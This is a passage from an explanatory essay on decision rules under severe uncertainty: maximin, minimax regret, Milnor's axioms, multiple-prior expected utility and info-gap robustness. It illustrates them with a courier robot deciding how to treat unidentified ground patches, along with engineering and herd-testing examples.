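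The courier robot has the same problem. If *q* were one in a million, crossing 1,000 patches would earn about 9,200 units on average and waiting at them would earn nothing, but maximin would still advise waiting. Harsanyi attributes this problem to a lack of continuity. He argues that a bad result should have less influence on the choice as its probability approaches zero, but under maximin its influence doesn't shrink.

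Defenders can reject the flight example because the traveller can look up how often planes crash, and maximin is meant for cases where no probability is credible. But an agent without a precise probability often still has some evidence. A robot whose operators have found 10,000 unidentified patches to be safe should act differently from one that has just left the factory. Under maximin, both wait, because no record of safe patches can prove that a hole is impossible.

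The designer also has to decide which remote possibilities to list. If the hole is on the list, it determines the choice. If it isn't, the lowest payoffs become 2 for crossing, 5 for creeping and 0 for waiting, and the robot creeps. Designers presumably leave out meteorites because a strike is so improbable. That is a judgement about probability, but under maximin it can only determine whether a possibility is listed, not how much weight it gets.

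Harsanyi agrees with Rawls that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but argues that this happens only when the act it selects has the highest expected utility, or close to it. In the courier example, this is true when *q* is above about 0.5. When *q* is 0.5, creeping has an expected utility of 0.4 and waiting has 0, so a robot that waits loses little. When *q* is 0.05, a robot that waits loses 7.74 in expected utility.

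### The case for minimax regret

Minimax regret counts what the agent misses by being cautious. Manski defends it for this reason in his 2026 paper, as do he and Dominitz in the paper they began in 2025. An act's largest regret is the most it can fall short of the best choice, so it measures how much harm the agent's ignorance of the true state can do. Maximin ranks acts only by their worst results, even when no other act could have improved them.

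Manski illustrates the difference with a choice between two medical treatments when the evidence gives only a range for how well each one works. Suppose that treatment A saves between 40% and 60% of patients and treatment B saves between 30% and 90%. A planner using maximin picks A, because its worst case is 40% rather than 30%. A planner using minimax regret compares how far each treatment could fall short of the other. A could fall short by up to 50 percentage points (if A saves 40% and B would have saved 90%), and B by up to 30 (if B saves 30% and A would have saved 60%), so the planner picks B. With two treatments whose ranges are independent, minimax regret always favors the one with the higher midpoint, here 60% for B against 50% for A.

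If the planner can give different treatments to different patients, minimax regret advises giving B to 50/(50 + 30), or 62.5%, of them and A to the rest. Regret is then about 19 percentage points whichever treatment turns out to be better, compared with a maximum of 30 without splitting. Maximin still assigns everyone to A.

The same calculation applies to a fleet of robots. Suppose that a new kind of patch appears all over a city, and that the patches are all firm, all soft or all holes. Maximin has every robot wait, whereas minimax regret has ten in every thirteen creep and the other three wait. The average regret is then about 4.6 on firm ground, 1.2 on soft ground and 4.6 at a hole. No other division gives a lower maximum, and if every robot crept, the maximum would be 6.

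Regret can also help a designer set a sensor's threshold without knowing how common holes are. Manski proved that when an agent chooses between two acts on the basis of data, its regret in each state is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from the wrong choice. Suppose the robot can only creep or wait, and it creeps unless a range sensor reports a hole. Wrongly waiting on firm ground loses 7 units, and wrongly creeping at a hole loses 6. If the sensor reports a hole on 20% of firm patches and misses 10% of holes, the robot's regret is 1.4 on firm ground and 0.6 at a hole. A threshold that makes both error rates 15% would change these to 1.05 and 0.9, reducing the largest regret from 1.4 to 1.05.

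Statisticians more often fix one error rate by convention. In medical trials they usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. Manski objects that nothing in the theory justifies these figures and that they are set without regard to how much harm each error does. The same criticism applies to classifiers whose designers set the threshold so that 95% of known images pass.

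Manski thinks that when no act dominates the others, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. He counts minimax regret, maximin and expected utility as reasonable rules, and doesn't claim that minimax regret is the correct one. Savage, by contrast, included minimax rules in a list of "ill-founded" statistical devices in the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*. By then he thought that statisticians should use personal probabilities.

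### How an unused act can change the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two acts can depend on a third that the agent doesn't choose. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954.

Suppose the courier robot gains a fourth act, calling a repair crew. If there is no hole, the call wastes time and money, for a payoff of −4. If there is a hole, the crew covers it and the robot delivers its parcel late, for a payoff of 5. The best payoff at a hole rises from 0 to 5, so the regret of every other act at a hole also rises by 5.

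| Act | Regret if firm | Regret if soft | Regret if hole | Largest regret | Largest regret before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 3 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Creep | 3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Wait | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Call the crew | 14 | 9 | 0 | 14 | – |

The largest regret from creeping rises from 6 to 11. The largest regret from waiting is still 10, because it comes from firm ground, where the crew is no help. The robot therefore waits instead of creeping, and it doesn't call the crew. If the crew works until six o'clock, the robot will wait at unidentified patches all afternoon and creep over them in the evening.

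Under Chernoff's condition, an agent that gains a new act may switch to it or keep its old choice, but it shouldn't switch from one old act to another. Eric Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* (1979) shows that this condition is somewhat weaker than requiring a fixed ranking of all acts. Minimax regret violates even this weaker condition. Expected utility and maximin satisfy it, because an act's expected utility and lowest payoff don't depend on which other acts are available.

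A defender can point out that the effect has limits. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, note that adding a dominated act never changes the regrets of the others, because it doesn't raise the best payoff in any state. Giving the robot the option of driving into a wall would make no difference. People's choices, however, do change when a dominated option is added. In an experiment Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of participants took a good pen instead of $6 in cash. When a second group was also offered an ugly pen, 46% took the good one, though only 2% chose the ugly one.

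Defenders can also say that the change makes sense given what regret measures. Once a crew is available, a robot that knew about the hole could gain 5 units by calling, so not knowing does more harm than before. This explains why the regrets change, but I don't think it justifies the switch. Waiting makes no use of the crew, and creeping into a hole damages the robot as much as before.

Manski's defence doesn't answer the objection directly. He judges rules by the consequences of the choices they lead to, instead of starting from conditions on choice. A designer can limit the problem by fixing the list of acts in advance and checking whether any act that the robot would never choose affects the result. In the courier example, that check would show that the crew option does.

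### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules more systematically in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 memorandum for the research institute RAND that was published in a book in 1954. He listed axioms, which are conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities might satisfy. Equal weights, maximin and minimax regret each break one of the nine axioms below.

| Axiom | What it requires | Rule that breaks it |
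|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all acts, and if *a* ranks above *b* and *b* above *c*, then *a* ranks above *c* | None |
| Symmetry | The labels of acts and states make no difference | None |
| Domination | An act with a higher payoff in every state ranks higher | None |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds as payoffs approach certain values also holds at those values | None |
| Linearity | Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding one number to all of them, makes no difference | None |
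| Convexity | If two acts rank equally, tossing a coin between them ranks at least as high | None |
| Row adjunction | Adding an act does not change the ranking of the others | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state makes no difference | Maximin |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two with the same payoffs makes no difference | Equal weights |

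Minimax regret violates row adjunction, as in the repair crew example, and equal weights violate column duplication, as in the lists with several kinds of hole. Maximin satisfies Milnor's continuity axiom despite Harsanyi's complaint, because the axiom is about small changes in payoffs and his complaint was about small probabilities.

Maximin has its own failure, as odd as the one in the crew example. Suppose the city starts paying 7 units for every hole that a robot finds, whether the robot crosses, creeps or waits. At a hole, the payoffs for these acts become −13, 1 and 7. The lowest payoff is now −13 for crossing, 1 for creeping and 0 for waiting, so maximin switches from waiting to creeping. But the reward doesn't depend on what the robot does, so it gives the robot no reason to change its act. The regrets and the differences in expected utility stay the same.

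A designer who writes a payoff table for maximin has to compare payoffs across states and decide, for example, whether waiting at a hole is as good as waiting at a stain. Minimax regret uses only the payoff differences within each state, so the designer doesn't need that comparison but must be more careful about which acts to include.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, explain that maximin is the only rule that satisfies the axioms of ordering, symmetry, domination, continuity, convexity, column duplication and row adjunction, provided that every state allows the same range of payoffs. Each axiom looks harmless, but together they lead to the behaviour that Harsanyi objected to.

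For example, suppose an act yields 1 in one state and 0 in another. Column duplication lets us split the second state into 99 copies, so the act yields 1 in only one of 100 states. Row adjunction lets us add 99 more acts, each yielding 1 in a different one of those copies, and by symmetry all 100 acts rank equally. Picking one of them at random gives an expected payoff of 0.01 in every state. By convexity, this ranks at least as high as the original act, so a certain 0.01 is at least as good as that act. With a million states, the same is true of a certain 0.000001. By continuity, it is also true of a certain 0, so the possible gain of 1 gives the original act no advantage.

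Without convexity, the best payoff can count as well as the worst. In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, using weights the designer chooses. With equal weights, crossing scores (10 − 20)/2 = −5, creeping scores (7 − 6)/2 = 0.5 and waiting scores 0, so the robot creeps. It waits if the weight on the best payoff is below about 0.46 and crosses if it is above about 0.82. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), an essay that reconstructs Hurwicz's argument, proves that a few similar axioms imply that only the best and worst payoffs count. The robot's payoffs on soft ground therefore don't affect this choice.

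Puppe and Schlag found that the case for maximin weakens when some states are better than others whatever the agent does, because the axioms then also allow a rule that ignores the bad states. In the courier's original table, the best payoff at a hole is 0, which is also the worst payoff on firm or soft ground. If no other payoffs are possible, a designer could satisfy all the axioms by ignoring the hole and applying maximin to the other two states, which would make the robot creep. Symmetry normally prevents this by requiring the same treatment for every state, but here the payoffs at a hole cannot be swapped with those on firm or soft ground.

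Every rule has to give up something. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves this with a slightly stronger domination axiom, under which an act ranks higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. His proof needs only three acts:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
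| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B each have the same payoff in state 2 as in state 3, so column duplication lets us merge those states when comparing the two acts. A then yields 2 and 1, and B yields 1 and 2, so they rank equally by symmetry. B and C also rank equally, because swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. A and C must therefore rank equally. But C is as good as A in states 1 and 3 and better in state 2, so it should rank higher. Because of this contradiction, no rule can satisfy all the conditions.

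Maximin violates the stronger domination axiom. Suppose the robot could edge around the patch, for a payoff of 4 on firm or soft ground and 0 at a hole. Edging around is better than waiting, but maximin ranks them equally because both have a lowest payoff of 0. Ranking an act above any act it dominates, and using maximin otherwise, fixes this but makes the ranking intransitive. In Gustafsson's table, the revised rule ranks C above A but ranks both equal to B.

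A designer therefore has to decide which failure matters least in the given situation. TU Delft's slides treat row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as unimportant, and favour equal weights. For unidentified patches, equal weighting seems worse than either of the other two rules, because the weights depend on how many kinds of hole somebody thought to list.

### The worst expected payoff over a range of probabilities

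Designers often know more than maximin can use but less than expected utility requires. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation in 1989. The designer gives a range of probabilities, calculates each act's lowest expected utility anywhere in the range, and picks the act for which this is highest:

value of act *a* = min over *q* in the range of EU(*a*, *q*)

The expected utility of crossing is 9.2 − 29.2*q* and that of creeping is 6.8 − 12.8*q*. Both fall as *q* rises, so each is lowest at the top of the range.

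| Range of *q* | Cross | Creep | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 6.28 | 5.52 | 0 | Cross |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.96 | 0 | Creep |
| 0 to 0.6 | −8.32 | −0.88 | 0 | Wait |

If the range shrinks to a single value, the rule becomes expected utility maximization. If it extends from 0 to 1, the robot waits, as it does under maximin. Between these extremes, the robot can act on incomplete evidence. For example, the record with 40 unchecked patches out of 100 gave a range of 0 to 0.4. At 0.4, crossing has an expected utility of −2.48 and creeping 1.68, so the robot should creep. If the operators later show that the share is at most 0.1, it should cross.

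This rule largely avoids Harsanyi's objection. A hole with a probability of at most one in a million hardly affects the expected utility of crossing, so the robot crosses. The rule also passes Chernoff's test, because an act's lowest expected utility doesn't depend on the other acts.

The worst case is sometimes at the bottom of the range. Calling the repair crew has an expected utility of −4 + 9*q*, which is lowest when *q* is lowest, because the call is then most likely to be wasted. If *q* lies between 0.5 and 0.7, calling has an expected utility of at least 0.5, while creeping could have one as low as −2.16, so the robot should call. A Bayesian would object that this comparison judges calling as if *q* were 0.5 and creeping as if *q* were 0.7, and *q* can't have both values.

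The city's reward changes the robot's choice here too, as it did under maximin. With a range of 0 to 0.6 and no reward, the robot waits. If it receives 7 units at every hole whatever it does, the lowest expected utility rises to 3.32 for creeping but stays at 0 for waiting, since *q* might be 0 and the reward might never come. The robot therefore switches to creeping.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) helps interpret the rule's advice by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, which requires it to be at least as good as the alternatives under every probability in the range. It is subjectively rational if nobody can convince the decision maker that it is wrong. When *q* ranges from 0 to 0.1, crossing is better than creeping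 at every value, so everyone who accepts the range should agree to cross. When *q* ranges from 0 to 0.3, crossing is better below 0.146 and creeping is better above it. Everyone who accepts this range should still agree not to wait, but the reason to prefer creeping to crossing is caution, not the evidence.

That caution can be excessive. A robot that knows only that *q* is between 0 and 0.6 acts like one that knows *q* is 0.6, even if most of the evidence points to a value near 0. The designer must also choose where the range ends. If it ends at 0.52 the robot creeps, and if it ends at 0.54 it waits, though the designer could rarely distinguish these endpoints using records of unidentified patches. Info-gap robustness also relies on worst cases but doesn't require the designer to fix the width of the range in advance.

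## What does info-gap robustness advise, and how does it differ from maximin?

In info-gap decision theory, a designer chooses the lowest result they would accept, rather than the width of a range, and asks how wrong the estimate of *q* could be before each act falls short of that result. An info-gap is the difference between what a decision maker knows and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. The theory's founder, Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, recounts in *Info-gap Theory of Decision* that it grew out of his work on the reliability of mechanical structures.

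### Payoffs, errors and a requirement

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the method with a beam supported at both ends and carrying an uncertain load. The analysis has three parts. A system model gives the result of a choice, which here is the bending moment a load produces in the beam. A requirement defines which results are acceptable, which here means that the bending moment must not exceed the value at which the beam fails. An uncertainty model starts from a nominal estimate of the load and surrounds it with larger and larger sets of possible loads, each containing the smaller ones. The size of a set, *h*, is the largest error it allows, so at *h* = 0 the set contains only the estimate. The analyst does not have to specify how large the error really is.

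The robustness of a design is the largest *h* at which even the worst load in the set meets the requirement. If the estimated load is the same all along the beam, at *w* newtons per metre, the worst bending moment is (*w* + *h*)*L*²/8, where *L* is the length of the beam. Setting this equal to the critical moment *M* gives

robustness = 8*M*/*L*² − *w*

For example, a 4-metre beam with a critical moment of 3,000 newton-metres and an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre has a robustness of 500 newtons per metre, so the load can exceed the estimate by up to half before the beam fails.

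For the courier robot, the system model is the expected utility of each act, which depends on *q*. Suppose the nominal estimate of *q* is 0.05, roughly the upper bound that 60 clean patches would support. The set of size *h* contains every *q* within *h* of 0.05, apart from impossible values below 0 or above 1. The requirement, *r*, is the lowest expected utility that the designer will accept. The robustness of an act *a* is then

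robustness(*a*, *r*) = the largest *h* such that EU(*a*, *q*) ≥ *r* for every *q* within *h* of 0.05

For crossing and creeping, the worst value in each set is again the highest, 0.05 + *h*. The robustness of crossing is therefore (9.2 − *r*)/29.2 − 0.05, and that of creeping is (6.8 − *r*)/12.8 − 0.05.

| Requirement *r* | Cross | Creep | Wait | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.0425 | Fails at the estimate | Fails at the estimate | Cross |
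| 3 | 0.162 | 0.247 | Fails at the estimate | Creep |
| 0 | 0.265 | 0.481 | Cannot fail | Wait |

With a requirement of 3, creeping is good enough as long as *q* is no higher than 0.297, almost six times the estimate. Crossing is good enough only up to 0.212. The requirement applies to the average result, so a creeping robot that meets it still loses 6 units whenever the patch is a hole.

### Robustness curves

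A robustness curve shows how an act's robustness changes with the requirement. *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) describes a trade-off common to these curves, in which a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error. The slope shows how much performance the designer must give up for extra robustness. To tolerate an additional error of 0.1 in *q*, the designer must lower the requirement by 2.92 units for crossing but by only 1.28 for creeping.

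The second property is that an act has no robustness if the designer requires exactly the result the model predicts. Crossing has an expected utility of 7.74 at the estimate, so if the designer requires 7.74, any increase in *q* leads to failure. Ben-Haim concludes that predicted results are a poor basis for choosing between designs when the model may be badly wrong. Waiting is an exception to this property, because its payoff is 0 however wrong the estimate is.

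The curves for crossing and creeping meet at a requirement of about 4.93, where both acts tolerate an error of 0.096. Crossing is more robust above that requirement and creeping below it. Ben-Haim finds the same pattern in many choices between a promising but uncertain option and a familiar one. In one of his examples, a manufacturer drills a hole in a metal plate under tension and can polish the hole or leave it unpolished. Stress concentrates around the hole's edge. An unpolished hole should be perfectly round, with a predicted stress of 2.0 times that in the surrounding plate, but drilling may leave fine blemishes that raise the stress. Polishing removes the blemishes but makes the hole slightly off-round, which gives a predicted factor of 2.9. The curves meet at a factor of 3.3, so info-gap robustness advises leaving the hole unpolished if the factor must be lower than that and polishing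 it if a higher factor is acceptable.

Errors can also be favourable. Ben-Haim's second measure, opportuneness, is the smallest error that would make a much better result possible. Unlike robustness, it is better when low, because a small error is then enough. Suppose the designer would count an expected utility of 8.5 as a windfall. Crossing reaches it if *q* is 0.026 lower than the estimate. Creeping never reaches it, because even with no chance of a hole it averages only 6.8. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. This would favour crossing at a requirement of 4.93, where the two options tie.

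### Where the requirement comes from

Given the payoffs, the requirement determines what the courier robot does:

- above 7.74, no act is good enough even if the estimate is right, so robustness cannot rank them
- between 4.93 and 7.74, the robot crosses
- above 0 and below 4.93, it creeps
- at 0 or below, it waits.

The requirement therefore needs its own justification. Without one, a designer can get any of the three acts by adjusting *r*. Sometimes an outside body supplies the justification, as when a regulator demands that the probability of failure be below one in a million per year. If the courier company needs an average of 3 units per patch to cover its costs, 3 is a natural requirement. Ben-Haim argues that people who talk about maximizing often have a requirement too. Stockbrokers may advertise that they maximize their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of having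 beaten other brokers. Ben-Haim calls aiming for a good enough result satisficing, a term he takes from the economist Herbert Simon.

A requirement also treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose the designer requires 6.5 and *q* turns out to be 0.30. Crossing then has an expected utility of 0.44, and creeping has 2.96. Both fall short, so the rule doesn't count creeping's much higher expected utility in its favor. That makes sense if a contract pays nothing below 6.5. Otherwise the rule ignores information that the designer has already put into the payoff table.

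The opposite problem occurs at a requirement of 0. Waiting can't fail, so the robot waits even if the estimated chance of a hole is one in a million. Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies here too. If the designer raises the requirement to 0.01, waiting fails and the robot creeps, so a negligible change in the requirement has a large effect on the robot's behavior.

A reader of Ben-Haim's 2019 blog post *Managing innovation dilemmas* raised a similar concern. If a $100 loss would bankrupt a firm, the reader wrote, info-gap analysis seems to rule out every plan that might lose $100, however unlikely the loss. Ben-Haim replied that decision makers control the trade-off between how good a result they require and how confident they want to be of getting it. Cautious people can accept a modest result in return for high robustness, and bold people can require a better result and accept less robustness.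 This is true, but it means that the designer's attitude to risk enters through the requirement as well as the payoffs.

Info-gap robustness passes Chernoff's test, since an act's robustness doesn't depend on which other acts are available. Adding the repair crew doesn't change the ranking of crossing, creeping and waiting. Info-gap robustness does less well with the city's reward of 7 units for every hole found, which again changes the choice even though it favours neither act. The reward makes the curves for crossing and creeping meet at a requirement of 5.95 instead of 4.93, so if the designer keeps the requirement at 5, the robot switches from crossing to creeping.

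### A robot at the foot of a slope

Robustness can also show that the available information doesn't support a choice. Berleant and Anderson (2007), in *Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, apply this idea to a robot that has to deliver a cart of cargo. It can take a long, safe route or pull the cart up a hill. Assuming that the cart is much heavier than the robot, the robot can climb if

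friction × mass of the robot > mass of the cart × tan(angle of the slope)

The robot knows its own mass but can only estimate the rest. It judges the cargo's weight from its size, the friction from the colour and shine of the surface, and the hill's angle from stereo cameras. If the hill is gentle and the cargo small, the robot can climb with confidence even if its estimates are far off.

For harder cases, Berleant and Anderson give each uncertain quantity a pair of curves that bound its possible probability distributions. The gap between the curves represents how much the robot doesn't know. Software then combines the bounds on both sides of the inequality. In their example, the probability that the robot can climb the hill is between 0.19 and 1.

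They conclude that this range may be too wide to support either climbing or staying on the flat. The robot should instead consider what information would narrow it. Part of the width comes from making no assumption about how the two sides of the inequality are related. If the robot could establish that they are independent, it would get a better estimate without measuring the hill again. So its first decision is whether to investigate whether they are.

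The requirement determines when the robot knows enough to act. Berleant and Anderson give the example of an act whose chance of being correct lies between 40% and 90%, on a mission that requires at least 85%. The act may be the best one available, but the robot should gather more information until the bottom of the range reaches 85%. A rule of always picking the best-looking act would not show that more information is needed.

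Berleant and Anderson calculated the example without testing it on a robot, and they did not intend the numbers to be physically realistic. They also use fixed bounds and don't calculate how far the bounds could widen before the robot should choose differently. A designer could add that step by setting a minimum robustness. If the courier robot had to tolerate an error of 0.3 at a requirement of 3, neither crossing nor creeping would qualify, and the robot would have a reason to find out more about the patch.

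### Is it maximin under another name?

Moshe Sniedovich, who has campaigned against info-gap theory in Australia since 2006, argues that the theory renames an old idea. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) describes its robustness model as a simple case of Wald's maximin. He also equates the model with the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it may become unstable.

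Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, sets out the proof again. It lets the decision maker choose the size of the error along with the act. In the courier example, the robot names an act and an error *h*, and an opponent then picks any *q* within *h* of 0.05. The robot scores *h* if the act still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. With a requirement of 3, the robot can guarantee a score of 0.247 by naming creeping and an error of 0.247. If it names creeping and 0.30 instead, the opponent picks a *q* of 0.35, the expected utility falls to 2.32 and the robot scores 0. The best it can guarantee with crossing is 0.162, so maximin selects creeping with an error of 0.247, which is the same answer info-gap gives.

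The two rules are also linked without this trick. Suppose one designer fixes the error at 0.25, so that *q* can be anything up to 0.30, and applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The robot creeps, which guarantees 2.96. Suppose another designer takes that 2.96 as the requirement and looks for the act that tolerates the largest error. The robot creeps again, because creeping has a robustness of 0.25, the same error the first designer fixed, and crossing has a robustness of only 0.164.

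Ben-Haim accepts that the two rules sometimes lead to the same choice but maintains that they answer different questions. Worst-case analysis works out how bad things could get, which requires knowing how large the error could be. With info-gap analysis, the user instead needs to know what result is acceptable, and then works out how wrong the model could be before the result falls short of that. In his view, info-gap analysis suits people who can't identify a meaningful worst case. A probability does have a formal worst case, since *q* can't exceed 1, but using it would make the robot wait at every patch. Ben-Haim warns that such formal worst cases can make an analysis uselessly conservative.

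The two designers can disagree if their inputs don't match. If the first still allows an error of 0.25 and the second requires 6.5, the first robot creeps and the second crosses. The second designer may even agree that the error could be as large as 0.25. Both actions would then miss the requirement in the worst case, but crossing meets it over a wider range of *q*.

Sniedovich replies that Ben-Haim has misunderstood what "worst case" means in this model. In Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, the worst case for a requirement is that the act violates it. Every set of errors either contains a violation or doesn't, so it doesn't matter that the sets can grow without limit.

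Sniedovich is right that info-gap robustness mathematically fits the general form of maximin, once the error counts as part of the decision. But Ben-Haim's distinction still matters in practice. A courier company can probably work out how much it needs to earn per patch, but its engineers may have no idea how far off their estimate of *q* is, so they would find the info-gap question easier to answer.

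### When the two rules agree

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, worked out conditions under which the two rules must give the same answer. They started with a herd of 250 animals arriving at a border, where inspectors have to decide how many to test. The cost of testing rises steeply with the number of animals tested. If a test comes back positive, the authorities destroy the herd, at a cost of 100,000 units. If an infected animal gets through, the loss is 10 million units. The inspectors know almost nothing about the probability that an animal is infected, except that it is very small.

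For the info-gap analysis, Troffaes and Gosling considered infection probabilities from 0 to *h* and looked for the number of tests that allows the largest *h* while keeping the expected loss below a limit.

| Limit on expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 0.04% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.15% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.22% |

A stricter limit leads to fewer tests because the inspectors can keep to it only if infection is very rare, and in that case they don't need to test many animals.

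Troffaes and Gosling compared this with two other methods. In a Bayesian analysis with an average infection probability of 0.16%, testing 10 animals was also the best option, with an expected loss of almost exactly 3 million. The other method rejects an option only if some other option does better at every infection probability in the range. With probabilities up to 0.15%, it kept every option from 1 to 10 tests, so the info-gap answer was at the cautious end of the remaining options.

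Their first theorem explains the agreement with worst-case analysis. It uses the smallest worst-case loss that any option can achieve at each size of error *h*. The info-gap choice for a given loss limit is the same as the worst-case choice for a given *h* if this smallest loss equals the limit at *h* and starts to rise as soon as *h* increases further. The courier robot meets both conditions at an error of 0.25, with payoffs in place of losses. Its best guaranteed payoff there equals the requirement of 2.96 and falls as the error grows.

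Two counterexamples show that each condition is necessary for the guarantee. In the first, the worst-case losses jump. For an error of size *h*, option A's worst-case loss is *h* if the error is at most 1 and 3 + *h* if it is larger. Option B's worst-case loss is always 1 higher. With a loss limit of 3, both options are acceptable for errors up to 1 and neither is acceptable for larger errors. Info-gap analysis therefore rates them as equal, although A's worst-case loss is lower at every size of error. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would follow the worst-case rule here and choose A.

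In the second counterexample, option A's worst-case loss is 0 up to an error of 1, and option B's is 0 up to an error of 2. Each loss rises after that point. A designer who looks only at an error of 1 sees no difference between the options. Info-gap analysis with a loss limit of 0 selects B because it tolerates twice the error, and this time they agree with info-gap.

The courier example contains a case of the second kind. If the error can be as large as 0.481, *q* can reach 0.531, where creeping has an expected utility of 0. Creeping and waiting then have the same worst case, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. Info-gap analysis with a requirement of 0 selects waiting because it would still earn 0 if the error were larger.

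A second theorem applies when the designer varies the requirement. As long as the best worst-case result keeps getting worse as the error grows, no info-gap choice in the corresponding range is worse than another option under every probability considered. As the courier's requirement falls from 7.74 to 2.96, info-gap first selects crossing, then creeping, which are the two acts that remain defensible when *q* is anywhere between 0 and 0.30. A robustness curve can therefore show which acts deserve consideration, even to a designer who doesn't want to set a requirement.

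### What if the estimate is worthless?

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the analysis measures every error from the estimate and stops at the first failure, even though Ben-Haim recommends his theory for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich compares the analysis to searching for treasure around downtown Melbourne because the estimate is there, when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia. An act that does well close to the estimate and terribly everywhere else could still look more robust than an act that fails once nearby and does well everywhere else.

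Ben-Haim replies that the size of the robustness already deals with this. The larger the errors an act tolerates, the further from the estimate the designer can be confident in it. He leaves the analyst to judge what counts as large, which is hard without some idea of which errors are likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing, the general approach to which info-gap belongs, seems plausible only because people tacitly use the probabilities they are supposed to do without.

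Sniedovich's concern about distant surprises doesn't apply to crossing or creeping. Their expected utilities fall steadily as *q* rises, so an act that fails at one value of *q* also fails at every higher value. In other problems, an act might fail only in a narrow band of values and succeed again above it, and its robustness would not reflect that.

An unidentified percept makes the problem with the estimate worse, because there may be no estimate at all, and info-gap analysis can't begin without one. A robot that has checked 60 similar patches has some basis for an estimate like 0.05, while a new robot has none. The designer could put in an arbitrary number, but then it matters whether that number affects the choice.

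With only *q* unknown, it doesn't affect whether crossing or creeping is more robust. With a requirement of 3, the estimates below give these results.

| Estimate of *q* | Robustness of crossing | Robustness of creeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.202 | 0.287 |
| 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.247 |
| 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.147 |
| 0.25 | Fails at the estimate | 0.047 |

As long as both acts meet the requirement at the estimate, creeping is more robust than crossing by about 0.085. An act's robustness is the distance from the estimate to that act's limit, which is 0.212 for crossing and 0.297 for creeping, so moving the estimate changes both distances by the same amount. The estimate can still determine whether an act meets the requirement at all, and at an estimate of 0.35 neither act does.

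The designer could therefore leave out the estimate and just compare the limits. Troffaes and Gosling did something close to this when they started their range of infection probabilities at 0. Creeping meets the requirement of 3 at every value of *q* where crossing does, and at some where crossing doesn't, so it is at least as likely as crossing to be good enough, whatever the probabilities of the different values of *q*. Ben-Haim calls robustness a "proxy" for probability in cases like this, and notes that not every problem has this property.

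If the robot in the courier example can also call the repair crew, the info-gap choice depends on the estimate of *q*. Calling has an expected utility of −4 + 9*q*, which increases with *q*. Suppose the requirement is 0.1, just enough to rule out waiting. Creeping is then acceptable when *q* is below 0.523, and calling is acceptable when *q* is above 0.456. If the estimate is 0.47, creeping tolerates an error of 0.053 and calling only 0.014, so creeping is more robust. If the estimate is 0.51, creeping tolerates 0.013 and calling 0.054, so calling is more robust. A shift of 0.04 in the estimate reverses the choice, and a designer with no record of similar patches could not justify either estimate.

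A second unknown can have the same effect even when every act gets worse as its own risk rises. Suppose the robot can also take a side street, with a payoff of 6 if the street is clear and −4 if it is blocked. If the chance of a blockage is *b*, the expected utility is 6 − 10*b*, which meets a requirement of 3 as long as *b* is at most 0.30. If the estimate of *b* is 0.10, the side street still meets the requirement when that estimate is too low by up to 0.20. For creeping, the margin is 0.247 if the estimate of *q* is 0.05, so the robot creeps, but only 0.147 if the estimate is 0.15, so the robot takes the side street. The estimates no longer cancel out, because the robustness of creeping depends on the estimate of *q* and the robustness of the side street depends on the estimate of *b*.

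The designer must also decide how an error in *q* compares with an error in *b*. The calculation above treats an error of 0.1 in either one as equally large. If the robot has a recent map, the designer might reasonably think *b* is probably only half as far off as *q*, and let *b* vary by *h*/2 whenever *q* varies by *h*. The side street's robustness then doubles to 0.40, which beats creeping even when the estimate of *q* is 0.05. Traffic records could help the designer estimate *b* and judge how far off that estimate might be. For the unidentified patch, the designer may have no data for either the estimate or its likely error, and both now affect whether the robot creeps or turns into the side street.

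## What if the truth is not on the agent's list of possibilities?

Even a designer with no estimate of *q* has assumed that the patch is firm, soft or a hole. All four rules start from a list like this and cannot add to it. As Dominitz and Manski put it, decision theory studies choice among "known unknowns" rather than "unknown unknowns".

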